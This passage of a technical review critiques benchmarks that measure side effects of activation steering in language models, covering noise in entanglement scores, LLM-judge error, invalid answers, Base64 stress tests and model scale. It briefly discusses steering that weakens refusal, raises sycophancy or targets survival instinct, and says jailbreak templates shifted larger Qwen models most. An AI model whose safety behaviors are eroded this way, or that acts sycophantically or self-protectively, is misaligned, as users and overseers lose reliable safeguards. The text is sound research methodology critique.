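If steering targets refusal and has no true side effects, but a tenth of the verdicts on each untargeted dataset flip at random, the measured entanglement would be about 0.022, given the sizes of the datasets. The five DarkBench tests, four of social behaviors and one of distorting a user's meaning, would contribute 58% of that noise before the square root is taken. On the four tests of social behaviors alone, the noise would be about 3.0 points. The next table subtracts it from the published figures, which are in percentage points.

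| Steered behavior | Entanglement with social behaviors | With noise subtracted | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 12.9 | 12.5 | 99% |
| Hallucination | 4.2 | 2.9 | 62% |
| Bias | 3.7 | 2.1 | 67% |

The flip rate of one in ten is an assumption, and it is too high for some tests. On the two reasoning tests, it would produce 1.5 points of noise, but the measured entanglement was only about 1 point. Even so, noise at that rate is too small to explain the damage that refusal steering does to social behaviors, though it could account for much of the effect of bias steering.

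The harmful share, the fraction of the squared change that is harmful, also helps separate real effects from noise. Random flips would produce a share of about 50%, so the 99% for refusal must reflect a real effect. The 52% for bias steering's effect on hallucination is what noise alone would produce.

Siu and colleagues test individual changes for significance, correcting for the number of tests, but the entanglement score includes every change, significant or not. They could subtract the estimated sampling variance from each squared change, or steer with random directions of the same length and report how far each method exceeds that baseline.

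### Judges

LLM judges score the DarkBench replies, the replies to harmful requests, and the answers to questions about Wikipedia facts, which test extrinsic hallucination. To check the last two, Siu and colleagues had people annotate 100 outputs from each. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the judge and the person agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The judge agreed with people on 96% of the replies to harmful requests (kappa 0.92) and 93% of the factual answers (kappa 0.86).

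For DarkBench, SteeringSafety relies on the paper that introduced the benchmark, which found an average kappa of 0.71 between human annotators and GPT-4o, the judge SteeringSafety uses. SteeringSafety has no human annotations of its own for these replies because its researchers felt they lacked the context to judge them consistently. If chance agreement is 50%, as the other two results imply, a kappa of 0.71 means that GPT-4o and a person disagree on about one reply in seven, or 16 of 110.

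Random mistakes make side effects look smaller. If the judge is wrong 14.5% of the time, whether the right verdict is yes or no, a true fall of 30 points will look like a fall of about 21. Mistakes that depend on the steering are worse, because they can create a change or hide one. For sycophancy, for example, the judge must decide whether the chatbot shows "even slight dishonesty" to reinforce the user's views. A steered model that became warmer without becoming less honest might be judged sycophantic more often. The kappa of 0.71 was measured before SteeringSafety existed, so it doesn't cover replies from steered models. Agreement with a second LLM judge wouldn't establish that the verdicts are correct either, as the study of 67 behaviors showed.

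Siu and colleagues advise readers to treat the DarkBench results as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements". That seems right, because judge error could not plausibly explain their largest reported loss on social behaviors, 76%, but it might explain a loss of 4 points.

### Answer format

In eight of the 17 main datasets, the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, and a program checks whether that token contains the right letter. If the model writes anything else, the answer is invalid. Siu and colleagues chose this method because an operator would care if steering made a model stop following the required format.

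The method failed on TwinViews, the test of political leaning. These are the shares of invalid answers in the standard experiments:

| Dataset | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning (TwinViews) | 35.1% | 66.7% | 0.1% |
| Commonsense morality | 2.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Implicit bias | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Invalid answers can look like a change of opinion. Suppose an unsteered model picks the left-leaning option on 60 of 100 questions and the right-leaning one on 40. Steering then makes it write something other than a letter on 30 randomly chosen questions. It now gives about 42 left-leaning answers, so the score falls by about 18 points and the model seems to have moved to the right, even though about 60% of its valid answers are still left-leaning.

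Siu and colleagues found very large differences between this method and one that compares the probabilities the model gives to the two letters, so they used the latter for TwinViews. The political shifts in their results therefore don't come from invalid answers. However, comparing probabilities always produces an opinion, even for a model that would have declined to take sides. If such a model gave one letter a probability of 0.2% and the other 0.1%, it would count as having chosen the first.

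The benchmark's prompts may partly explain the missing answer letters. For most multiple-choice tests, Siu and colleagues preceded the question with an instruction to give only the answer, but they left it out for political leaning and hallucination.

The scores on the other datasets, where few answers were invalid overall, still come from matching letters. But the published counts of invalid answers are totals over about 25 experiments per model. Llama-3.1-8B gave 644 invalid answers on commonsense morality, which has 750 questions per experiment. If these were spread evenly across experiments, they would lower each score by at most 3.4 points. If most came from one experiment, they could explain a collapse in that experiment's morality score. Counts for each experiment would show which is the case.

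On the remaining datasets, the model writes up to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, without reasoning first. A reply that opens with a warning and then gives harmful instructions might be scored as a refusal. The short answers also weaken the finding that reasoning is the most robust group of behaviors. GPQA, one of the two reasoning tests, asks graduate-level science questions, and a model that must answer with one letter can't work through them first. Steering might well disrupt a long chain of reasoning without this test detecting it.

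Steering can damage longer texts in ways that a one-letter answer can't show. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered models that were summarizing chat conversations, news and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors, at strengths from −5 to 5, to change the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of the summaries. Beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction, the models began to invent facts that fit the steering, more often for sentiment than for readability. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the steering direction.

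One study found that steering a single property at moderate strengths rarely changed the others. The exception was steering for toxicity, which also made summaries more negative, though steering for sentiment hardly changed toxicity. This is encouraging, but the study measured only four properties, and none was a safety behavior such as refusal or sycophancy.

### Steering that does little

A method can get a low entanglement score by failing to steer, as the refusal results for CAA, PCA and LAT showed. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement reveals this failure. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the ratio is 9.68 for ACE and 0.17 for CAA.

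Weak methods also lower the averages. The 12.9-point effect of refusal steering on social behaviors is an average across all five methods. If the three that failed had no effect, the average for DIM and ACE would be about 20 points.

An additional experiment shows why side effects are easier to interpret when steering works. Siu and colleagues steered models to give better answers to moral dilemmas. Qwen-2.5-7B barely improved, so finding few side effects there would mean little. Llama-3.1-8B improved by up to 21.2%. There, ACE and CAA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but they increased extrinsic hallucination and, perhaps surprisingly, both kinds of bias.

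Steering can cause side effects even when it fails to produce the intended effect. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B toward toxicity, the quality of its summaries dropped at steering strengths above 1, but the summaries became toxic only at strengths of 2 or more.

### FaithSteer-BENCH

Benchmarks can avoid rewarding weak steering by setting minimum requirements. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test whether a steering method controls its target, preserves general ability and keeps working when the prompts change. They choose the steering coefficient once, on separate calibration data, and keep it fixed. This resembles real use, where an operator can't retune the coefficient for every new kind of prompt.

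The comparison covers four methods that add a vector at one layer: CAA, PCA, a variant of PCA called TopPC, and ITI, which here uses the vector perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier. The coefficient is 1 for CAA. For the other three methods, it is 2 on Gemma-7B and 20 on the other models. The target behaviors include refusal, hallucination and survival instinct, and every question has two options. The main measure is the average probability the model gives to the option that shows the target behavior.

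Each method must pass three tests, which Ding and colleagues call gates. They report the results only for CAA and ITI, with refusal as the target, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B.

| Gate | Requirement | CAA passes | ITI passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Target probability of at least 0.70, a gain of at least 0.15, accuracy up by at least 0.05, and a variance of at most 0.02 | 0 of 4 models | 0 of 4 |
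| Utility | Accuracy on general ability tests falls by at most 2 points | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Robustness | Target probability stays at 80% or more of its normal value under every stress | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No combination passed all three gates. The methods differed most clearly on the utility gate, where CAA raised Llama-2-7B's average ability by 1.5 points and ITI lowered it by 11.3. This is the only gate that measures side effects, and it doesn't cover other safety behaviors, although Ding and colleagues had the test sets to measure them.

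The control gate is very strict. Llama-2-7B already gave the refusing option a probability of 0.65 before steering, which had to raise it to 0.80 to pass, but CAA and ITI raised it to only 0.77. None of the 128 published combinations of eight behaviors, four methods and four models meets the control requirements. CAA comes closest, with a gain of 0.14 for hallucination on Gemma-7B. The gate can therefore show that steering falls short of a standard, but it can't be used to rank the methods.

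The test sets are also small. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions per behavior. If so, three more correct answers are enough to meet the required accuracy gain of 0.05, which is less than the standard error of a single score.

A more serious problem is that the robustness gate can't separate a failure of steering from a failure to read the question. Ding and colleagues compare steered models with and without stresses such as assigning the model a role, giving it a rule to follow, relabeling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, translating the questions into Chinese, and computing the vector from fewer examples. The harshest stress writes the question in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. In all eight cases, Base64 lowered the probability of the intended answer to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing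 would give, probably because the models couldn't read the questions.

The one pass is misleading for the same reason. CAA on Gemma-7B kept 83% of its target probability because the probability started at only 0.58 and fell to 0.48. On Llama-2-7B, the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and CAA failed, though it ended slightly higher than on Gemma-7B. Weak steering therefore helps a method pass this gate too. A method that meets the control gate's minimum of 0.70 would need at least 0.56 under Base64, which it can't reach if the model is guessing.

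Steering held up better on the prompts without Base64, which assigned a role, imposed a rule or relabeled the options. On these, seven of the eight combinations kept at least 80% of their target probability. The exception was ITI on Llama-2-7B, which kept 77% under the imposed rule. For refusal, computing the vectors from a tenth of the examples changed the target probability for CAA and ITI by at most 0.03. These results give little support to Ding and colleagues' conclusion that steering is brittle when data is scarce.

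Some of the hallucination results need checking. For Llama-2-7B, the published table has identical numbers for hallucination and for accepting correction by humans, both for the unsteered model and for all four methods. One set is probably a copying mistake. It is more likely the hallucination set, because that set gives PCA a target probability of 0.36 without stress, while PCA scores between 0.60 and 0.68 when the prompts assign a role, impose a rule or relabel the options. The refusal results used for the gates don't have this problem.

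### Unreliable steering vectors

The control gate includes variance because an average gain can hide large differences between prompts. When Ding and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B toward refusal with CAA, the target probability rose by 0.12 on average. The variance was 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22, almost twice the gain, so steering probably lowered the target probability on a good share of the prompts.

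*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, examines why CAA works for some behaviors and not others, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama-2-7B. Steering was more reliable when the difference in activations between contrastive prompts pointed in a similar direction from pair to pair, and when the steering direction clearly separated the activations for the two kinds of prompts. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior.

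A developer could check both conditions before steering. But they concern the target behavior, and Braun's result doesn't show whether they also predict side effects.

Braun also computed vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Vectors that are equally good at changing the target might still differ in their side effects, as CAA and PCA did in SteeringSafety when they reduced extrinsic hallucination. An entanglement score therefore applies to one vector computed from one set of examples. Repeating the whole procedure with different examples would show how much the score varies, and this variation would add to the sampling error in the tests.

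### Models and scale

The broadest benchmarks use small models with public weights. SteeringSafety covers models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2024. FaithSteer-BENCH includes Llama 2, from 2023, and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The study of 67 behaviors used two Gemma 3 models from 2025, the larger with 12 billion parameters, and the older Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers need access to a model's activations to steer it, so outsiders can't run these tests on proprietary models. Anthropic could steer Claude 3 Sonnet because it developed the model.

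Studies of larger open models have measured fewer behaviors. Sprejer and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B but measured only the target behavior, coherence and general knowledge. Li and colleagues tested models as large as Qwen2.5-32B but mainly studied refusal. Braun and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, with 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families that have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters.

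The evidence on how side effects change with model size is mixed. Braun and colleagues found that larger models kept their summaries coherent and accurate at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. But Li and colleagues found that the two largest Qwen models changed the most under jailbreak templates. Larger models may therefore lose less fluency while their safety behaviors remain just as easy to disturb, which would make the damage harder to notice.

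The ranking of methods is only partly stable across three sizes of Qwen-2.5, although Siu and colleagues report that it is stable. LAT has the best ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for bias at all three sizes, and ACE has the best ratio for refusal and hallucination on the two larger models. But on the smallest model, DIM is best for refusal and PCA for hallucination. DIM's ratio for bias also goes from −2.75 to 0.54 to 6.88 as the models get larger. Because results change this much within one family, choosing a method for a 70-billion-parameter model from results on an 8-billion-parameter one would be risky.

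SteeringSafety requires immediate answers, so its scores may not carry over to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Siu and colleagues name these models as a natural next step. Steering would act on thousands of tokens of reasoning instead of a short reply. Small errors might accumulate over that length, or the model might correct them.
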